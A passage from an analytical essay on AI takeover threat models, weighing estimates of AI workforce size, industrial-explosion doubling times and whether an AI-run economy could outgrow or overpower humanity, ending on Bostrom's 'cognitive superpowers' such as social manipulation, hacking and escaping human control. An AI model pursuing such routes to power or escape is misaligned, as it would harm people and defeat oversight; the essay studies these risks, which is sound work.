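| 10^30 | 10^15 | 30 million |
| 10^28 | 10^14 | 3 million |
| 10^28 | 10^15 | 300,000 |

Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but his training figure is also on the low side, and he notes that her central values for both would give an even larger workforce. His estimate depends more on when human-level AI arrives. He assumed that it would arrive around 2036 and that a later arrival would only make the workforce larger. By the same logic, an earlier arrival would make it smaller, because the developer would have had less computing power for training.

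His training run is far beyond what any company can do now. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI used a capacity of about 10^25 FLOP a day to run its models. At that rate, the 10^30 FLOP run would take about 270 years. But the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If OpenAI's capacity grew at that pace, it would be a thousand times larger in about six years, and the same run would take about 100 days.

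A more current approach is to ignore training and estimate how many workers the existing chips could run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted tokens into workers in two ways. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. If a worker-day is instead the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take a person eight hours, the estimate is between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the chips' computing power by a guess at the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. All of these estimates are for the same hardware, so they differ almost entirely in what counts as one worker.

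A year later, the estimates were much closer to Karnofsky's. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips could be made from 2025 to 2027. According to Epoch AI's research page *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best current models, or billions on efficient open models. Li and Bye add that delays in building data centres could hold back some of this capacity.

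The comparison with 300 million needs correcting because Karnofsky imagined one developer with one system, while these chips will belong to many companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, and with that share they could run 7 to 51 million of the agents. The agents also do not yet match the workers he had in mind, since even the best models of late 2026 fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own office staff.

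The second correction may not last. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so an agent that is scarce and expensive this year may be cheap the next. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Memory and packaging are the tightest physical limits on this growth. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, so they can't get much more by outbidding other buyers and must wait for suppliers to expand.

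### What could so many workers do?

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies earn money and use it to rent hardware for more copies, while some of them research how to run copies more cheaply. On Cold Takes, he suggests that the copies' combined output could match or exceed that of all human workers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described something similar as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a passage quoted in *Counting AGIs*, he expects millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

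A large number of AI copies might not earn a large income. Karnofsky suggests the copies might do work such as scientific research, software engineering and financial trading, which pays well partly because few people can do it. A hundred million new traders would compete with one another for the same profits, and the price of code would collapse. New physical products would also be delayed by testing and regulatory approval, so a company that suddenly had hundreds of millions of researchers might earn little from them in the first year.

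The AI would also have to organise its virtual workers. In July 2026 the economist Phil Trammell argued in a piece for Epoch AI that progress may depend on how well anyone can divide research among millions of them, coordinate their work and combine the results. A thousand engineers, for example, can't design one bolt a thousand times as fast as one engineer can. Models of an intelligence explosion usually leave out the difficulty of organising research.

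These objections give more reason to doubt rapid wealth than rapid action. An AI exploiting a discovery needs the work done, whatever its labour would sell for, and some work can be divided almost perfectly among copies. Checking ten million programs for a newly discovered kind of flaw is ten million separate jobs, and so is writing a different message to each of ten million voters. A few million competent copies could therefore apply a discovery on an enormous scale in computer security and persuasion, so it hardly matters whether Karnofsky's figure is ten times too high. For weapons and industry, the copies would also need a way to do physical work.

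### How would physical work scale up?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how physical production might start to grow rapidly once AI can do the thinking that humans do. They call it a rough research note and are less confident in its conclusions than in those of their other work. It sets out three stages.

In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and get advice on each step from an AI that also plans the whole factory. A novice electrician could then work more like an experienced one. Forethought's estimate of the gain multiplies three factors:

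| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to manual work |
| All three | About 10 times | |

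This estimate is probably too high. Some firms are better than others because they have better workers, so multiplying the first two rows counts part of the gain twice. Other firms are better because of a good location or newer machines, which advice can't provide. Doubling the number of manual workers also won't double output until someone builds them tools and workshops.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. This lets the whole system reproduce, even though no single robot builds a copy of itself. One factory makes motors, another makes the machines that wind the motors, and a third makes steel for both. Together they can produce everything in the system, including more factories. Human labour no longer limits growth, which can then compound.

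The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are quicker to build, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Forethought uses animals with brains to guess the shortest possible doubling time. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so its guess is days or weeks. These animals show that physical systems can copy themselves that fast, but flies live on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. They don't do any mining or smelting, which is much of the work in an industrial economy.

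### How long would the robots take to double?

The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Forethought estimates how fast self-reproducing robots could double in number with today's technology if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies.

Forethought's preferred method estimates how long factories take to produce their own value. In 2022, American manufacturing held about $5.40 of machinery, buildings and other physical capital for every $2.60 of value it added that year. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. The cost of robots and the extra cost of building quickly would lengthen that time. But automated factories can run all night, and Forethought thinks that very capable AI management could make them two to four times as productive. Overall, it estimates a doubling time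 of about a year or less.

The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the usual productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and it costs around $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. This estimate is too short, because the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years of production. Doubling the robot population every year would require new factories every year, with their full cost paid upfront. After allowing for this, and then for cheaper design and management, Forethought again gets about a year. It gives this method less weight, and its final judgement in the appendix says more loosely that the first doublings would take a few years each, rather than months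 or decades.

The time it takes to double the number of robots should then fall as producers gain experience. In most industries, output has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and Forethought guesses one to five times for robots. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months, so the world has 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. The same growth takes two years if the doubling time halves after every doubling, and seven years if it halves after every five.

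### Could the whole economy double every year?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, without any new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace the workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, based this calculation on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. This makes it more complete than a count of robots, which leaves out most of what robots need.

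The mathematics is in his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If people consume nothing, an economy has three uses for what it makes: materials for other production, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A gives the materials that each industry uses per dollar of output, D the replacements it needs, and B the stock of equipment and buildings it must hold. The growth rate is g, and the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest g that such an economy can sustain. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by g.

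A made-up economy with one product shows how it works. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, which leaves 40 cents. If it takes 80 cents' worth of equipment to produce a dollar a year, then g is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, and the economy doubles in 1.4 years. Binder did this for about 400 industries and then added complications one at a time:

| Assumption, added to those above it | Doubling time, factories run as they do now | Doubling time, factories run day and night |
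|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computer chips do the work | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The second row is surprising, since robots seem like the expensive part. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But the economy can't double that fast, because the robot also needs machine tools, steel, buildings and electricity, which take much longer to pay for themselves.

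Today's economy is also poorly suited to this kind of growth because it produces plenty of restaurant meals but few machine tools. Binder therefore expects overall production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

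Binder and Forethought both arrive at about a year, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide. Both assume complete automation and rely on US capital data. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its preferred method, and Binder's series grew out of a project that Karnofsky started. The two figures are better read as a rough version and a careful version of the same estimate.

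### What would slow it down?

Energy is the hardest physical limit in Binder's model. Building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar power with batteries would double in about a year and a half with its factories running day and night, and on nuclear power slightly faster, not counting construction delays. The solar figure assumes four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was not nearly enough. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could eventually supply about 3,000 times the energy that the economy now captures, enough for between eleven and twelve doublings.

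Minerals limit growth less. As miners moved on to poorer ores, they would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc, but metal mining is such a small part of the economy that Binder's growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.77.

Construction time has a larger effect. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Steel in a half-finished factory could instead have gone into a machine that was already producing, so delay does the most to slow growth when everything else is doubling. If equipment sat idle for an average of six months and buildings for two years, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to about 18.

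Binder's method is least convincing where production depends on something that money can't quickly expand. A reader of the series suggested that advanced computer chips would be the real bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail. An input's share of cost doesn't show how much production depends on it. Spark plugs are a tiny fraction of a car's price, but a petrol car won't run without them. The model also assumes that twice the investment gives twice the output in every industry, but the machines that print the most advanced chips are among the most complicated products in the world. The shortage of AI memory suggests that demand can exceed supply in such industries for years.

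*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the debate, found that many critics who cite physical limits never calculate how much growth those limits would allow. It considered regulation a stronger objection, but noted that lasting restraint would probably need worldwide coordination against strong incentives. Binder makes the same point about American states, arguing that if one bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state. This may underestimate regulation, since governments have restricted nuclear power for decades despite its benefits. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, seems right to say that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

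Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody wants a new car every other day. This is a serious question for ordinary economic growth, but much less of an obstacle to a takeover, because an AI that controlled the factories could use the output itself. So could two governments in an arms race. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output.

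### How far has automation got?

All these calculations assume complete automation, which is much harder to achieve than automating a single task. Some factories already run with nobody inside, but people elsewhere still make their parts, drive the lorries, maintain the power lines and come in when a machine breaks. If machines do 99 of the hundred steps in a supply chain, the step that people do still limits output.

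Binder has examined how much of the chain machines could take over. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he sorted the tasks in the occupations that a self-reproducing economy would need, assuming that an AI could already do any remote job:

| Kind of task | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary without human workers, or possible to do remotely | Just over half |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
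| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% |
| Moving about and working with the hands | 33% |

Doctors, lawyers and babysitters are not counted, because an economy that only builds more of itself does not need them. Half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit the machines. About a third is outdoors, and 18% is maintenance and repair, which is the hardest to automate because every breakdown is different.

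By late 2026, automation had gone furthest in digital work. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, its coding agent Codex produces 99.8% of the company's weekly AI-generated text and code, and its use has spread well beyond programmers. But people still supervise the agents closely. OpenAI says that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed over six months needed human intervention. Outside the AI industry, the change is smaller. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published in August, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor.

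Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities and have covered hundreds of millions of kilometres. Komatsu and Caterpillar sell autonomous trucks for mines, and Built Robotics runs excavators without drivers. These systems work under limited conditions, and Waymo has to map each new city and adapt its software before starting service there. A general learner would not need that preparation, so the present state of driverless cars is better evidence about narrow AI than about the AI in premise 1.

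Robots that handle objects are improving fast from a low level. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, and factories around the world have millions of robot arms, most of which repeat preprogrammed movements. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a list of household-style challenges that he thought existing robots could not do. Within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using cameras and simple grippers. Holson then wrote a harder list, which no robot has completed. Few humanoid robots are being made. Unitree, one of the largest makers, shipped just over 5,000 in 2025, and Tesla has not delivered the 10,000 it promised for that year.

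Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, doubts that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and current designs don't try to reproduce them. Binder accepts this but thinks it matters little for industry. People with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass, and amputees farm and weld with a two-fingered hook. A machine can also have its welding torch mounted directly on its arm. His case is strong for factories, where engineers can redesign the work. For construction, he admits that he did not grade the tasks one by one, and says they "just look like" work machines could do.

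He also leaves out laboratories, reasoning that an economy can make more copies of existing designs without research. But they are essential to the takeover argument, which is about new discoveries. Robots that can build ten thousand copies of a known drone may still be unable to run the varied, delicate experiments needed to develop a new one.

Binder guesses that a few percent of tasks are beyond any machine that people could build today. The hardest are jobs done by feel in places the worker can't see, such as connecting a cable behind a panel, and threading floppy bundles of wire through a vehicle. He expects human workers to do these tasks, and calculates that if people had to do one task in twenty, the existing workforce could support a twentyfold expansion. An AI in open conflict with humanity could not count on willing workers, and leaving 5% of tasks undone might stop the other 95%.

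## Why does the argument need both abilities together?

Faster learning and large-scale automation could arrive separately. One AI might make discoveries without controlling any machines, and another might run a million machines without improving them. Comparing these AIs with one that has both abilities shows how much of the danger comes from the combination.

### How dangerous is one ability alone?

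Suppose an AI is the best weapons designer in the world but controls nothing outside its data centre. It designs an interceptor that could shoot down most missiles. People have to pay for it, check it and build it, and at any step they can refuse or keep the interceptors for themselves. The AI has made its owners more powerful, but it has gained nothing it could use against them.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI forecaster Ege Erdil compared cognitive effort without enough other inputs to an army with excellent leadership but only 100 soldiers. Erdil was talking about AI research short of computing power, but the comparison also fits an inventor without a factory.

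An AI that only discovers is realistic for weapons and materials, but hardly for digital work, because an AI that discovers something useful in computer security needs only computers to act on it.

Now suppose an AI runs ten thousand factories but never improves on today's methods. It can produce enormous numbers of drones, but all of a known design. Its opponents can take one apart, find its weaknesses and copy it. If they have robots of their own, they can copy the factories too. The AI leads only in quantity, and it keeps that lead only while its opponents are slow to expand production.

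Automation alone might still be enough to overpower humanity, since Binder's yearly doubling needs no new science. Economists usually think growth in the richest countries requires new ideas, but Binder replies that this assumes nobody can manufacture workers. He expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, so that a state with few people and many robots could field more firepower than a far more populous one.

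The argument doesn't strictly need both abilities. Automation alone could let an AI overpower humanity if the AI had a large enough head start in production and nobody copied it, which is roughly how Karnofsky's version works. But those conditions are hard to meet, because others can copy known methods. Discovery makes the lead harder to copy and can also make it grow faster.

### What does the combination add?

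An AI with both abilities could use its discoveries to improve its factories, which could then make more computer chips, instruments and test equipment for the next discoveries. Suppose two AIs start with identical factories that take a year to double. One never improves its factories, while the other improves them continually, so that each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. That reduction is close to the middle of the range Forethought guesses for robot makers as they gain experience.

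| Years since the start | Output without improvement | Output with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 17 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 148 times |

The growth in the right-hand column can't continue for long, since the arithmetic would make output infinite after five years. Until then, it makes a one-year head start increasingly valuable. If both sides double their output every year, the leader always has twice as much as a rival who began a year later. If both grow as in the right-hand column, the leader has 3.5 times as much after three years and almost nine times as much after four.

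Having both abilities does not guarantee this result. An AI could discover drugs and automate haulage without either activity speeding up the other. The argument also needs the premise, unstated in the numbered version, that the AI's machines can make what it discovers and that extra production supplies whatever its research is short of. One agent must also control both the research and the production, or the gains will go to somebody else.

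That premise is most likely to hold in AI itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, the design of chips, or the production of chips. The software loop needs almost no physical automation. The chip-production loop needs factories, power stations and mines, so the two abilities depend on each other there. Erdil, who doubts that software alone could produce an explosion, told Patel that the case for a feedback loop "gets a lot stronger" once hardware is growing too.

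Getting from automation to discovery is easier than the reverse. An AI that could do every job could do a researcher's job, so full automation would bring at least human-level discovery with it. Binder assumes that technology stays fixed, but expects this assumption to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones. Discovery doesn't lead to automation as directly, because somebody still has to build the first steelworks, however brilliant the inventor.

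### Does broad automation matter more than automated research?

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed the common view that AI will change the world mainly by doing research. They argued that research and development (R&D) contributes less to growth than people assume, and that AI will take over most ordinary jobs before it can take over research.

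Their historical case starts with American labour productivity, the output of an average hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More machinery, buildings and other capital per worker | About half of the total |
| Private R&D | 0.2 |
| Public R&D | About 0.2 |
| All growth in labour productivity | 1.9 |

R&D therefore explains only about 20% of the growth. Better management, practical experience and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest. The country's spending is split similarly, with about $5 trillion a year going to physical capital and $1 trillion to private R&D.

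Erdil and Barnett then ask which input AI should multiply to raise output the most. A 10% increase in labour raises American output by about 6%, probably around five times as much as a 10% increase in R&D does. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. On these figures, automating everybody's work would be worth far more than automating scientists' work.

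The figures are less damaging to premise 1 than they look, for two reasons. First, some of the growth credited to capital is a delayed effect of discovery. When a hospital buys its first MRI scanner, the statistics show more capital per worker, but someone had to invent the scanner first. Second, "learning" in premise 1 is broader than "R&D". It includes a factory improving with experience and a manager adopting a competitor's better method, both of which Erdil and Barnett count as alternatives to R&D.

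Erdil and Barnett's other argument concerns the abilities that research requires. They took a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one did. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex use of a computer. An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so they conclude that several waves of disruptive automation would come before any scientific explosion.

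Erdil and Barnett make a separate case about AI research, which needs no toxic materials. They accept that if research needed only thinking, an explosion driven by software alone would be about as likely as not. But they expect a shortage of experiments to hold it back, much as slow tasks do in Jones's model. One estimate of how easily machines can replace workers in American manufacturing is 0.7. Any value below 1 means that a shortage of one input increasingly holds back the other. If the same value held for AI research, the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

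In a comment on the same article on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that many of the bottlenecks in research are human limits. A scientist takes 28 years to raise and educate, can hold about ten things in mind at once, and manages only a few hours of hard thinking a day. Past automation removed none of these limits, so its modest effect on scientific progress is weak evidence about AI that would remove them all. The same critic argued that companies will automate AI research early, because a researcher who spends a month automating one narrow task could have spent it building a large number of artificial researchers, which would then automate thousands of tasks.

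Barnett replied that the article's claim was narrower than its critics supposed. The claim was that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by much less than automating labour in general. This is consistent with technological progress being important, because progress depends on the infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour that surround research as well as on the research itself.

That reply largely settles the economic question in Barnett's favour, but it barely affects the takeover argument, because a breakthrough in computer security might decide a conflict even if it hardly appeared in economic statistics.

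### Could one ability arrive long before the other?

If Erdil and Barnett are right, automation would come first and discovery would follow soon after. Millions of AI systems would be doing ordinary jobs before any AI could replace a research laboratory. If their critics are right, AI could surpass human researchers while people still did most physical work. It would then depend on people for several years to build its inventions, until its research led to automation.

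Events since 2025 favour the critics on AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded that "all the pieces are in place" for automating the engineering side of AI development. He was less sure that models would become creative enough to replace human researchers, which he said would depend on continued scaling. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026.

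Broad automation has advanced more slowly than test scores suggest. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many American occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. A sales manager has to notice when a sales report is needed, so a model that writes an excellent one on request hasn't taken over the manager's job.

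Erdil and Barnett's claim is more plausible for research outside computing. A biologist's or weapons engineer's work requires many of the physical skills that other jobs need, so an AI could not automate all of that work long before it automated factories. But it could automate AI research years before it automated factories.

Cotra's *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives a way to measure the gap. It asks what would happen to a sector if all the people in it stopped work:

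- **Adequacy:** output falls by less than 100%, because the machines can make at least some progress by themselves.
- **Parity:** losing all the people would slow progress less than losing the AI.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise without the people, because managing and feeding them costs more than they contribute.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Modern farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machines, but the tractors still need people to run them. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can only make a chess program play worse.

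Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories, their equipment suppliers and power plants. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years and says she would not be totally shocked to learn that it already has. Parity might take another couple of years. It would in effect give the field millions of researchers, so she thinks supremacy would follow within a year. The resulting systems could learn new skills, such as operating robots, mining ore and making semiconductors, from far less data. She expects that reaching supremacy in production would then mainly require deploying the AI and building enough machines for it to operate.

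In her sequence, then, discovery comes first and creates automation. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports her median dates for parity. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, adds his own for similar milestones:

| Forecaster | Parity in AI research | Parity in AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Early 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Greenblatt | Early 2031 | Late 2034 (includes the ability to win wars) |

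The gap is about two and a half years for Cotra and almost four for Greenblatt. Greenblatt warns that subtracting one median from another overstates the likely wait, because each milestone has some chance of coming very late. For another pair of milestones, his medians were three and a half years apart, but he expected a wait of only about 1.75 years. Both forecasts predate METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace, so Cotra and Greenblatt might now choose earlier dates.

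Cotra bases her conclusion about takeover on supremacy in production. She argues that an AI that had mastered so many physical and scientific skills would also be better without human help at practically any physical contest with a measurable result, such as launching a rocket or blowing something up. She places this stage well beyond barely self-sufficient AI. By then, she argues, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and it would be "trivial" for AI systems to take over if they wanted to.

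Most of this follows from Cotra's definition, but the claim that militaries would be automated does not. A government could keep soldiers in charge of its weapons even though that would be less efficient, just as people still hold chess tournaments without computers. Competition would push governments to give up that control, though some might resist for years. Cotra's inference is much stronger if governments have already handed their armies over to AI than if AI is only capable of running them.

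### How soon could an AI-run economy outgrow the rest?

Suppose an AI runs an economy that produces 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year, and the other 99% grows by 3% a year. Let G be the number by which the AI's output is multiplied each year. G is 1.3 if the output grows by 30% a year, 2 if it doubles every year, and 16 if it doubles every quarter.

1. After t years, the AI's output is G^t, and everybody else's is 99 × 1.03^t.
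2. The two are equal when (G ÷ 1.03)^t = 99.
3. Solving for t gives t = ln 99 ÷ ln(G ÷ 1.03).

If the AI's economy grows 30% a year, it makes up half of the world's economy after about 20 years. If it doubles every year, this takes 7 years, and if it doubles every quarter, 1.7 years.

Even the slowest of these rates would be extraordinary. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* illustrates "explosive growth" with a world economy growing more than 30% a year, and contrasts this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years. Binder and Forethought estimate that factories like today's could produce a doubling roughly every year, but not every quarter, so the fastest case would require discovering new ways to produce things.

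A small sector can also grow quickly for reasons that later disappear. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that, with humanoid robots, it is much easier to go from a few hundred to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. The AI's economy in this example would already start out larger than most countries' economies and would have to keep doubling from there.

The calculation also assumes that everybody else carries on as before. Suppose instead that the rest of the world copies the AI's methods after a delay, and from then on grows just as fast. The AI's share of world output then stops rising:

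| Growth of the AI's economy | Time to reach half, if nobody copies | Final share if others catch up in growth after 2 years | Final share if they do so after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 20 years | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Doubling every year | 7 years | 3.7% | 22% |
| Doubling every quarter | 1.7 years | 71% | Over 99.9% |

The best reason to think the argument needs both abilities is that discovery could make an AI's growth faster and harder to copy. Automation with known methods might double the AI's economy every year, but others could learn those methods. If they needed only two years to match its growth, the AI would still have less than 4% of world output. But if the AI kept discovering better methods and its economy doubled every quarter, others would be far too late if they took two years to match it.

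Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the same problem for countries. It assumes that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, so a larger economy pulls away from a smaller one even if both grow by the same rule. Under that assumption, any country or group of trading partners with more than half of world output could eventually outgrow the others. The United States has about a quarter now, but Forethought thinks the US share could pass half if the country led in AI.

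This rule works against an AI that starts with 1% of the economy. If the other 99% had the same technology and traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the AI's. The AI would therefore need to keep its technology to itself until its economy was no longer small.

Keeping the technology secret could be expensive. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside any one country, so an American AI company would earn more by letting its systems direct, say, German workers in German factories. The resulting robots would be in Germany, where engineers could take them apart and improve them. Forethought considers this spread of technology the most convincing objection to its argument. A government could forbid the sales, but it would give up a great deal of income and might lose customers to China.

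An AI in sole control of its economy would not have competing companies eager to make those sales. A reader of the LessWrong version of the article argued that secrets would also be easier to keep, since human spies could not join a company made up entirely of AIs. The reader thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The argument about secrecy is reasonable for methods that never leave a data centre. It is much less convincing for machines that the AI sells abroad, and if the AI avoids this problem by selling nothing, it has to make everything it needs.

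Forethought also considers a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI, which acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and then has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, because nine doublings of $1 trillion make $512 trillion. With yearly doublings, it would need nearly nine years. Forethought at first thought such fast growth unlikely, but later judged it more plausible for a company whose AI had already gone through a software intelligence explosion.

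### Is a larger economy a more powerful one?

An AI could produce half of the world's output without having half of the world's power, or even control over that output. For example, an AI can run a factory that belongs to a pension fund, and a court can order the fund to close it. In his interview with Patel, Erdil also doubted that all AI systems would form a single side even if they did most of the world's work, and asked why young people don't band together against the old. Patel answered that AI systems may be copies of one another, which would make it easier for them to cooperate. That is a fair reply for copies of one model, but a weaker one for rival models from different companies.

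Military power depends on what an economy makes as well as how much. Japan's economy is many times the size of North Korea's, but only North Korea has nuclear weapons. An AI could also become dangerous long before its economy was the largest. Governments together spend roughly 2.5% of world output on their armed forces. An AI-run economy with 5% of world output could match that by devoting half of its production to weapons. If it started at 1% and doubled every year, it would reach 5% within two and a half years. It would still face the weapons that governments already had.

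A summary of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, claims that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The number presumably comes from the roughly 30 years that countries have recently taken to double their output. But a larger economy doesn't always have better technology. India's economy is several times as large as Switzerland's, and its technology is not decades ahead. The claim is plausible only if the larger economy grew by inventing better things. If an AI doubled its output by building more of the same factories, it would have twice as many drones as its rival, but they would be no better.

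## Does beating humans in narrow domains add up to power over them?

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), no elite player today could hope to win a single game against the best chess program. The best Go programs are also stronger than any human player. Yet these programs don't control anything, including the computers they run on.

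An AI could overtake people in one domain after another without gaining any power over them. For example, an ordinary laptop can run programs that beat every human at chess, Go and arithmetic, but its owner can still turn it off.

In 1958 the AI researchers Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, combined rules that chess masters had helped to write with enormous speed. A grandmaster might consider 100 positions in a turn, and a machine more than 10 million. Anicker concludes that such victories mostly showed how bad humans are at calculating. Deep Blue could not have played draughts or practised law.

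Faster learning doesn't remove the problem. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human advice about which positions are good. A later program based on it used strategies unknown in professional chess. This is the kind of learning and discovery that Premise 1 describes, but all of it concerned a board game.

Being the best in a narrow domain doesn't necessarily bring power over others. Magnus Carlsen has been the best human chess player for more than a decade without gaining any political power. Chess isn't strategically valuable, but the same objection applies to domains that are. Suppose one program is the best in the world at computer security, another at persuasion and another at running factories. If they belong to different companies and do what their customers ask, they are just very good products. To argue that these skills add up to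 power over humanity, one would have to explain why they would all serve a single goal.

Chess programs did gain one sort of power. Anicker, who examined 271 hours of professional commentary, describes how the programs became the authority on which moves are good. People might hand over decisions in medicine or law to AI in the same way, without any struggle. But chess players defer to the programs only about chess, not about other matters such as who gets the prize money.

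### Can an AI use one ability to gain the others?

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that an AI would not need every ability at the start, because it could use some abilities to acquire others. He picked out six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, lists them with their uses:

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for | How it might lead to other abilities |
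|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | It builds the social skills it lacks |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | It works out which ability to acquire next |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control | It gets human AI researchers to improve it |
| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure | The money pays for research |
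| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance | It sells its inventions |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking control | It hires people who have the skills it lacks |

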